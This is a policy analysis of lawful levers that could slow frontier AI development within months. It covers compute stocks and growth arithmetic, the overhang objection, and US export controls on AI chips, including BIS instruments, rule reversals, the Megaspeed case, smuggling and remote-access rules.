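# Levers that could slow frontier AI development within months

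## What counts as a lever, and what it would slow

Frontier AI development means building AI models that can do more than any existing model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models every few months. The largest developers by computing power used are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the five companies covered by Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

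A lever is a lawful act that would slow frontier AI development and that an identifiable person or body has the power to take. That person or body is the lever's holder, such as a company board or an official who can refuse an export license. Slowing can mean a pause, which temporarily stops the improvement of frontier models, or pacing, which holds their improvement to a chosen rate.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Their proposals depend on rivals and governments acting together despite competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition, so it matters who else could slow the work and how soon.

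Many things slow AI development, or look as if they should, without being levers. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to the economist Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The wait holds data centers back, but nobody chose it for that purpose. A duty to report isn't a lever either, because a company that files its reports on time can train as fast as before. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

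This report does not cover sabotage or military force, which other work addresses. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world, in which states slow each other's AI projects by interfering with them or threatening to.

### What developers do with their chips

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. Shorter rounds of post-training then teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

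Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run a copy of it. Models are also easy to copy, since the weights of the top openly available ones come to about one terabyte. A developer could delete a trained model and still have no way to prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Barnett concludes that governments would find it much easier to restrain training than the use of trained models. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat limits on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities, because a limit on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

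Developers also use chips for research experiments. Before a big training run, they test their ideas in smaller ones, sometimes called derisking runs. The research group Epoch AI counts these separately from the final training run, which produces the version customers get. Epoch AI estimates that final runs of released models took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024, and that the share was also small at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A ban that covered only the largest runs would therefore leave most research computing unaffected. It would still delay the next model, since experiments alone don't produce a finished one. But the developer could improve its methods during the ban, and would probably make up some of the lost time afterwards.

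### From a lithography machine to a released model

The path to a new model begins with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes them. Chip designers create the patterns, and Nvidia dominates the design of AI accelerators, the chips made for training and running models. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of accelerator supply at about 86 percent.

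A factory then turns the design into chips. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, most of them at one company, TSMC. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories making the world's AI chips at fewer than 20. Each accelerator also needs very fast memory stacked beside the processor, all of it supplied by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one working part.

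The finished chips go into servers in data centers. Some developers own their data centers, but others mainly rent. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing power in 2024. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63 percent of the cloud market. Utilities, grid operators and their regulators control the electricity, except where a data center generates its own. The developer decides what to train and when to start, even if it doesn't own the chips. It also decides when to release the model, unless a government steps in.

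Akimitsu compares these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, fast memory 4,174 and cloud services 1,410. One company, or the government with authority over it, could therefore close an early step alone, while several companies would have to act together to close a step nearer the model.

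Price matters much less than supply at the early steps. If an input makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 1 percent, and a developer racing its rivals will pay. If nobody will sell the input, the chip can't be made. So a refusal to supply the input might count as a lever, but a tax or tariff on it hardly would.

### Training, growth and release

A lever can act on current training, on the growth of computing power, or on the release of finished models. Most of the analysis below depends on the differences between these, though people often talk about them as one thing.

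A court order to stop a training run, a cloud company's refusal of service and a power cut all act on installed compute, the AI chips already working in data centers. Work on those chips stops when these measures take effect. Depending on how broadly the lever's holder acts, this may stop only the big training run or the experiments as well.

Export controls, limits on lithography machines and refused building permits slow the growth of computing capacity. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity had risen 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A developer that loses its future deliveries still keeps the chips it has, and it gets more out of them over time because better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites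 estimates that range from 3 times to 60 times a year, or between 1.7 and 7.7 times in six months at a steady pace, so the rate is very uncertain. Barnett thinks that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips.

Restricting release is hard to classify as a lever. A developer may have to withdraw its best model from sale, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that two models were going offline for all customers because of a US export-control order. Customers lose the model that day, but the developer still has the weights. It can keep training a successor, and its engineers can keep using the withdrawn model to help build it.

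Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. They argue that the models a company uses privately shape what it can sell later, and when. They quote Amodei saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude." Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. The company reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version.

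Withdrawal could slow development, because lost sales leave less money for chips. It could also speed up research slightly by freeing chips that had been serving customers. For a company with cash in hand and its computing already under contract, the freed chips would probably have an effect before the lost revenue did. The effect also depends on the wording of the order. The June order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models, so it restricted work inside the company, which a plain sales ban would not do.

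Laws built around release have the same weakness. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, could be enforced only after a company released a system externally. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use, but they don't define trigger words such as "extensively". The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those developed and used solely for scientific research. A lever on release slows frontier development only if it slows the training or research behind the next model, and that has to be shown in each case.

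### The four tests

The claim that a given lever would slow frontier development rests on four premises:

1. The holder has the lawful power to do the act.
2. The holder would use that power quickly.
3. Developers cannot get round the act with stocks, substitutes or other suppliers.
4. The measure survives courts, lobbying and politics.

All four premises have to hold, so a lever that seems likely to succeed at each step can still be unlikely to work overall. If each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

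Lawful power means authority that exists now. A bill is not a lever until it passes, and a statute that might cover AI is a weaker lever than one that plainly does. Having power is separate from being willing to use it. The leading AI companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, as Huamani and Chan point out, but it is unclear whether any of them would do so while its rivals kept going and investors waited for what could be record-breaking share sales.

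Whether a developer can get round a measure depends on what other computing power is available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer cut off by one cloud company could therefore look elsewhere, and SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. It is less clear how much of the remaining capacity a developer could use at short notice, because other customers have contracts for it and a frontier training run needs a great many chips working closely together.

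A measure can pass all these tests and still not last. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days. Opponents of any American measure will also argue that it helps China, because a lever that binds only American companies leaves Chinese ones free to carry on. Using a looser definition of "frontier," Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones.

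### What "within months" means

A lever's speed depends on its time to act and its time to effect. Time to act is how long it takes from the decision to use the lever until it binds someone. Time to effect is how long it takes from then until frontier development is measurably slower. The two can differ greatly. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it was complying. The order affected customers immediately, but it may never have slowed the training of the next model.

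A lever works "within months" if it has a measurable effect on frontier development within six months of the decision to use it. That period includes both the time needed to put the lever in force and the time it then takes to have an effect. A rule that takes four months to write and three more to affect development misses the cutoff by a month. An order that is binding overnight qualifies even if its effect takes five months to appear.

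"Measurable" means slower than developers would otherwise have gone, which outsiders cannot easily judge. Release dates are a poor guide because a company can hold back a finished model or release one early. Idle chips, a postponed training run or a cut in experiments would be better evidence. But regulators cannot reliably find out which systems a company is using internally or what those systems can do, as Kwon and Casper stress. The most useful records, which show how much computing went into training and experiments each week, belong to the developers and the companies that run their data centers.

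## Why stopping new chips acts more slowly than stopping computers already running

Switching off computers that are already running reduces available compute at once. Stopping deliveries of new chips leaves those computers running and only prevents additions, so the loss, compared with continued deliveries, starts at zero and grows every month.

How quickly the effect of stopping new chips grows depends on how fast the stock was expanding before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, and about 16 million were running. The stock had tripled in a year. At the 2.6-fold pace given earlier, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, about 42 million would be running by the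 end of 2026. The biggest developers have added chips faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI, for example, roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

If a developer's computing power normally grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years without new chips it has 1/gᵗ of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The table gives the shortfall for three rates of growth.

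| Growth before the stop | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times a year | 8% | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| 3 times a year | 9% | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 4 times a year | 11% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Ordering a developer to switch off half of its machines has the same effect on the first day as stopping deliveries of new chips has after six to nine months.

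Even these numbers overstate the effect of stopping new chips, because they assume that no more chips go into service from the first day. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 4 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were sold but not yet running. If they take six months, the figure is 8 million. Blocking new sales but letting buyers install chips they had already bought would therefore let the running stock grow by another 25 to 67 percent. The delay may now be shorter, since CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

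Holding chip deliveries steady would slow growth much less than stopping them. A stock that has just tripled got two-thirds of its chips in the past year. If the same number arrived each year, the stock would still grow by 67 percent in the next year and 40 percent in the year after. A cap on the number of chips also wouldn't prevent growth from better chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection of 2.25-fold yearly growth, attributed a factor of 1.35 to better chips and 1.65 to making more of them.

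Chip controls take even longer to affect finished models. A commenter on *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay about rivalry between the United States and China, estimated that chip controls adopted in 2025 would start to affect Chinese models in 2027, and that controls on chipmaking equipment would start to do so around 2030.

### What a developer can do with the chips it has

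Training a single frontier model takes only a small share of a large developer's computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to remarks by Anthropic's chief science officer in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers typically get 15 to 35 percent of that in pretraining, the long first stage of training. On those assumptions, Anthropic could have done 10²⁶ operations in three to seven days with all its chips, or in one to two months with a tenth of them. Post-training uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of operations would take longer, but a developer with this much computing power doesn't need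 new chips to train its next model.

A developer that stopped receiving new chips could keep enlarging its training runs at the usual rate for a while by moving chips from other work, but it would eventually need more. Suppose its computing power tripled every year until all deliveries stopped, and its largest run had been getting 10 percent of its research computing. Raising that share to 40 percent would give the run four times as much computing power, an increase that normal growth would have taken ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years to provide.

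The assumed 10 percent is close to the earlier estimate for OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Going from 9.6 to 40 percent equals 1.3 years of growth if the stock triples yearly, 1.5 years if it grows 2.6-fold and one year if it quadruples. The developer gains nearly 11 months by a stricter measure, the growth of frontier training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020.

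All of these are longer than six months, so stopping deliveries might not shrink the largest run in that time. The true gain could be larger or smaller. The 9.6 percent covers all of OpenAI's final runs in a year, so the largest one had a smaller share and more room to grow. But Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the actual calculations was probably higher. A developer also can't easily combine chips scattered over many data centers, and it can shift computing to the largest run only once. Raising that run's share from 10 to 40 percent cuts the computing left for experiments and other research by a third, which hurts the model after next.

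Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Moving half of its inference chips to research would increase research computing by 50 percent, equal to about four months of growth if computing triples each year. Moving all of them would gain under eight months and leave the company unable to serve customers. Anthropic has less to move. Its stock-market filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third went to serving customers.

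Customers' payments fund the chips, which limits how many a developer can divert from serving them. Anthropic's computing costs came to 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a deep cut in service would soon leave it short of money. Diverting fewer chips would lose less revenue, because inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A developer could serve the same customers with fewer chips, unless lower costs led those customers to use the models more, as they have so far.

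The last source of additional computing is other people's chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which left almost 10 million running elsewhere. OpenAI could have doubled its computing by renting a little over a sixth of those. Anthropic's rental from SpaceX includes a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had been using. If the five developers had taken every other AI chip in the world, their combined computing would have grown by at most a factor of 2.6.

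If deliveries of new chips stopped worldwide, frontier companies would bid up the price of existing computing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion of computing in the third quarter under short-term commitments, even though this cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. A stop to deliveries would therefore probably limit smaller users of AI chips before it limited the companies at the frontier.

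### Better methods, and whether they need more chips

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. If each factor triples every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Freezing a developer's stock of chips would cut that growth to threefold, so the developer would take six months to make the progress it used to make in three.

Threefold is at the low end of the estimates of yearly efficiency gains given earlier, which ran up to 60-fold. A chip freeze achieves less when methods improve faster. At 60-fold, a developer with frozen chips would keep almost 80 percent of its normal growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

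This arithmetic is wrong to treat the two factors as independent, because researchers need chips to test new methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, companies short of computing power have more reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, but testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of computing power.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into developing 36 innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that caps on computing would probably not slow such innovation much on their own. The doubling would also take time to constrain a company that can't add chips. If an experiment uses 1 percent of the company's chips today, its successor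 a year later would use 2 percent, which is still easy to accommodate. The study covers only the first stage of training, so it is weaker evidence about the reasoning and tool-use training that has driven much recent progress.

AI systems now do part of this research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, a developer whose AI systems are good at research might keep speeding up on the chips it has. Tadepalli (2026) replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, and that METR credited AI with the speedup from both the higher productivity and the added chips.

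Tadepalli uses a formula from researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. When labor and computing grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share reduces it to 44 percent.

The formula also shows how both sides can be partly right. If AI multiplied the labor available for research by ten, progress would go ten times faster with ten times the computing, but about 3.5 times faster with no extra computing. AI systems doing research would therefore weaken a chip freeze, because progress would still speed up, but most of the possible speedup would require more chips, which would make chips more valuable.

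By the same formula, taking away half of a developer's research computing immediately slows its software progress by 27 percent. Stopping chip deliveries slows progress more gradually. If the developer's computing would otherwise have tripled in a year, progress after six months is 22 percent slower than it would have been, and after a year it is 39 percent slower.

The exponents are assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt them in both directions. Tadepalli's correction depends on Anthropic being able to add chips as fast as its researchers' productivity grows. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But the high price it pays for short-term capacity suggests that it can't get as much as it would like, in which case AI deserves more than 44 percent of the credit. The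 formula may also understate the need for chips, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments. AI systems that do research also run on chips. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12 percent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional AI system doing research leaves fewer for experiments.

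### The overhang objection

Critics often argue that a pause in training would gain little lasting delay, because chips would keep arriving and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers would put this whole "overhang" of unused chips and ideas into one run. The next model would be a single large jump, which would leave people less time to adapt than a series of small steps.

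If chips and efficiency both triple during a one-year pause, the first run after the pause could use nine times the effective compute of the last run before it.

But the developer would have reached that ninefold level by the same date without a pause. It would end up ahead of its old path only if it used the pause more productively than a normal year. A ban on large runs frees only a few chips for experiments. If final runs take 9.6 percent of research computing, the ban leaves about 11 percent more for everything else, which would speed up software progress by roughly 5 percent under Greenblatt's formula. The likely result is a year without new frontier models, then a rapid return to the old path. Whether that is better than steady progress depends on what people do with the year and how much they would have learned from the models that nobody trained. A government could soften the jump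 by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, if it still had the power to do so when the pause ended.

Chips will keep arriving only while somebody pays for them. Contracts would keep many deliveries coming through a short pause. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to lease $63 billion of Broadcom chips, with deliveries starting in 2027. During a longer pause, customers and investors would have less reason to fund growth, and chip orders would probably fall. The supply of ideas isn't guaranteed either. A method that researchers have never tried at full scale may fail there, and if AI does a growing share of the research, a year without a better model is a year in which the AI doing that research doesn't improve.

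How far the overhang objection applies depends on what a lever leaves running. It applies most to a court order, government order or company promise that stops only large training runs, because chips and ideas both keep accumulating. If a cloud company refuses service or a grid operator cuts the power, the developer's experiments stop too, so new methods come more slowly, though chips may still pile up. A ban on releasing models creates almost no overhang, since the developer keeps training. But finished models accumulate during the ban, so the public may see a jump when it ends.

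Stopping new chips removes half of the overhang objection. If no chips are delivered for a year, only better methods accumulate, so the first training run afterwards has three times the effective compute instead of nine. This works only if factories stop making the chips. If a government blocks only deliveries, the chips go to a warehouse or another buyer, and the overhang builds up there instead.

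Barnett and colleagues propose stopping chip production worldwide. They suggest that this could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or on research. But efficiency triples every year, and ten years at that rate would make the same chips almost 60,000 times as productive. A delay of decades would therefore require progress in methods to slow greatly once the supply of chips stops growing. Barnett and colleagues also say that the plan's effect depends on how early it starts. This is correct because, while the stock of chips triples yearly, each year of waiting leaves developers with three times as many chips when production stops.

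## Export controls on AI chips

An export control is a rule that requires a license to send goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a license for chips exported from the United States and for many chips that never enter the country.

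The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment came from such technology. TSMC's factories rely on American equipment, so BIS can require a license when an Nvidia chip goes from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026.

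A license requirement amounts to a ban only if BIS refuses the licenses. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve some. BIS can open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing which chips need a license.

### A rule, a listing or a letter

BIS can impose a license requirement by publishing a rule, by adding a company to its Entity List, or by writing to a company directly.

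A published rule binds everyone who trades in the chips it describes. Most federal agencies have to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them before it takes effect, a process that often lasts more than a year. BIS can skip these steps. Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to impose its latest chip rule without prior notice or comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS filed that rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, with comments open until January 19. But the 132-page rule had to be drafted first, and BIS often gives companies time to comply.

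An entity listing restricts sales to a named company. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies to list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listing usually covers far more than AI chips, since the license requirement can extend to every product under BIS's control. It binds sellers once BIS publishes it, which can happen within days of the committee's decision.

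The fastest instrument is the "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. BIS has to identify a risk that its regulations already name, such as the use of a chip in a Chinese supercomputer. An official can give the notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. BIS doesn't publish the letters, so the public usually learns of one when the recipient warns its investors. In August 2022, BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, six weeks before it issued general rules. Each letter binds only its recipient, so BIS has to write separately to every competitor. BIS later used these letters against AI models as well.

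Companies have little chance of overturning any of these measures in court. They usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary or badly reasoned decisions, but the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control work from that law. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a China-based textile maker challenged its entity listing, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but both are hard to prove.

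The instruments differ more in how they expose BIS to lobbying. A whole industry can criticize the text of a rule, and a listed company can petition the committee for removal. A company that receives a letter has to apply for a license or, as Nvidia has done, persuade the administration to change its mind.

### Who gets the chips that BIS holds back

Export controls redirect AI chips to other buyers rather than reducing the supply. When Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese buyer, it can usually sell to an American one, or ask TSMC to make a different chip with the same factory capacity. Demand for computing is so strong that Anthropic has been paying extra for short-term capacity, which suggests that other buyers would quickly take any chips held back.

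Export controls that slow Chinese AI developers may slightly speed up American ones by leaving more chips for other buyers. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a tenth of this year's chips, and the other buyers' stock would have grown 2.8-fold. If BIS blocks the Chinese sales and the other buyers take those chips, their stock grows threefold instead, giving them about 7 percent more computing power at the end of the year than they would otherwise have had.

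The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designs its rules to protect American supply. In January 2026 it opened the way for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but it required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and that production for China would not take factory capacity from American users (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing, would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States if they wanted its broadest authorization to build abroad.

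The definitions in the 2018 Act make it very difficult for BIS to use its powers to restrict chip supply inside the United States. An "export" is a shipment out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person. A "reexport" goes from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" changes the user or use of an item within a foreign country. These definitions don't cover a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas or a shipment from Taiwan to Texas. The provision on releases to foreign persons does not cover hardware, so BIS couldn't use it to stop a foreign engineer in Texas from working with the chips.

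BIS does have indirect options, because the parts of an American server often cross other borders first. Manufacturers assemble many Nvidia servers in Mexico, so the chips inside them may go from Taiwan to Mexico, which counts as a reexport. When TSMC's Arizona factory began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, the wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which counts as an export. BIS has a license exception for production abroad, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept in November 2026. BIS could delay machines meant for American developers by requiring licenses for these shipments, withdrawing the exception and refusing applications.

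Nobody has tried blocking exports of server parts to cut off supply to American customers, and it would be a weak lever. Companies could move assembly to Taiwan or the United States and ship the finished servers directly. The export control statute authorizes controls for national security and foreign policy, so a judge might well find that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had exceeded its powers by blocking parts for this purpose.

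BIS could more plausibly restrict the data centers that American developers build or rent abroad. That would slow part of their growth, but they could still compete for chips and data center space at home. Limiting chip purchases inside the United States would require a legal authority other than export controls.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The October 2022 rules required licenses for China-bound chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but communicated more slowly. BIS took a year to restrict those chips too. Its new rule changed the limits and added a worldwide license requirement for any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export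 Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a slower chip with very fast memory that was well suited to inference.

On April 9, 2025, BIS told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and lost a further $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. The effective ban had lasted about three months. In August, Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so few went to China anyway.

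In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule and gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later.

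That announcement also left many in the industry unsure which parts of the older rules BIS still meant to enforce. The worldwide requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies dated from November 2023, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that it legally remained in force. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such companies during the year in between. Even after the guidance, BIS let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

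Sales to China itself became easier during the same period. The January 2026 rule moved the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the terms included a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume. Yet Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying in November that Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. The H200 exceeds that limit, so either the policy had changed again or administration officials disagreed about what it was.

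### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Export controls originally covered where chips went, but not who used them over the internet. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy, and train a model on them.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers later needs a license then. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet its reporting conditions.

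*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The scandal centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Authorities in the United States and Singapore investigated whether Megaspeed had passed Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Its assets grew roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (ABC News, 2026).

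Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The New York Times had reported that American officials believed she was a Chinese spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion on this, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back less than two weeks later, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed within hours, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

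The scandal probably affected the new rule's timing more than its content. BIS released the rule a few days after the resignation, too soon to have written it from scratch. The law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and by January the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access. Commerce may not have led the effort. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

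Megaspeed's listing shows that the government can wait a long time to use a fast instrument. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department took over the case as a criminal investigation. Rogelberg's *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted the company blacklisted for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". When BIS finally listed Megaspeed, it cited a significant risk of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. BIS could have listed Megaspeed earlier without proving a crime.

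### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling has been large enough to matter. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip was as powerful as an H100, 140,000 chips would have provided about 2 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then, or about an eighth of what Anthropic was using a year later.

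In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The cases show that smuggling can reach a commercial scale, but not how much goes undetected.

Renting is more useful than smuggling for a developer that wants a big training run, because the chips come in a working data center. Renting is also easier to police, because the data center's operator knows who is paying for the chips. The new rule applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese and other covered customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size would take 12 to 28 years to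 complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

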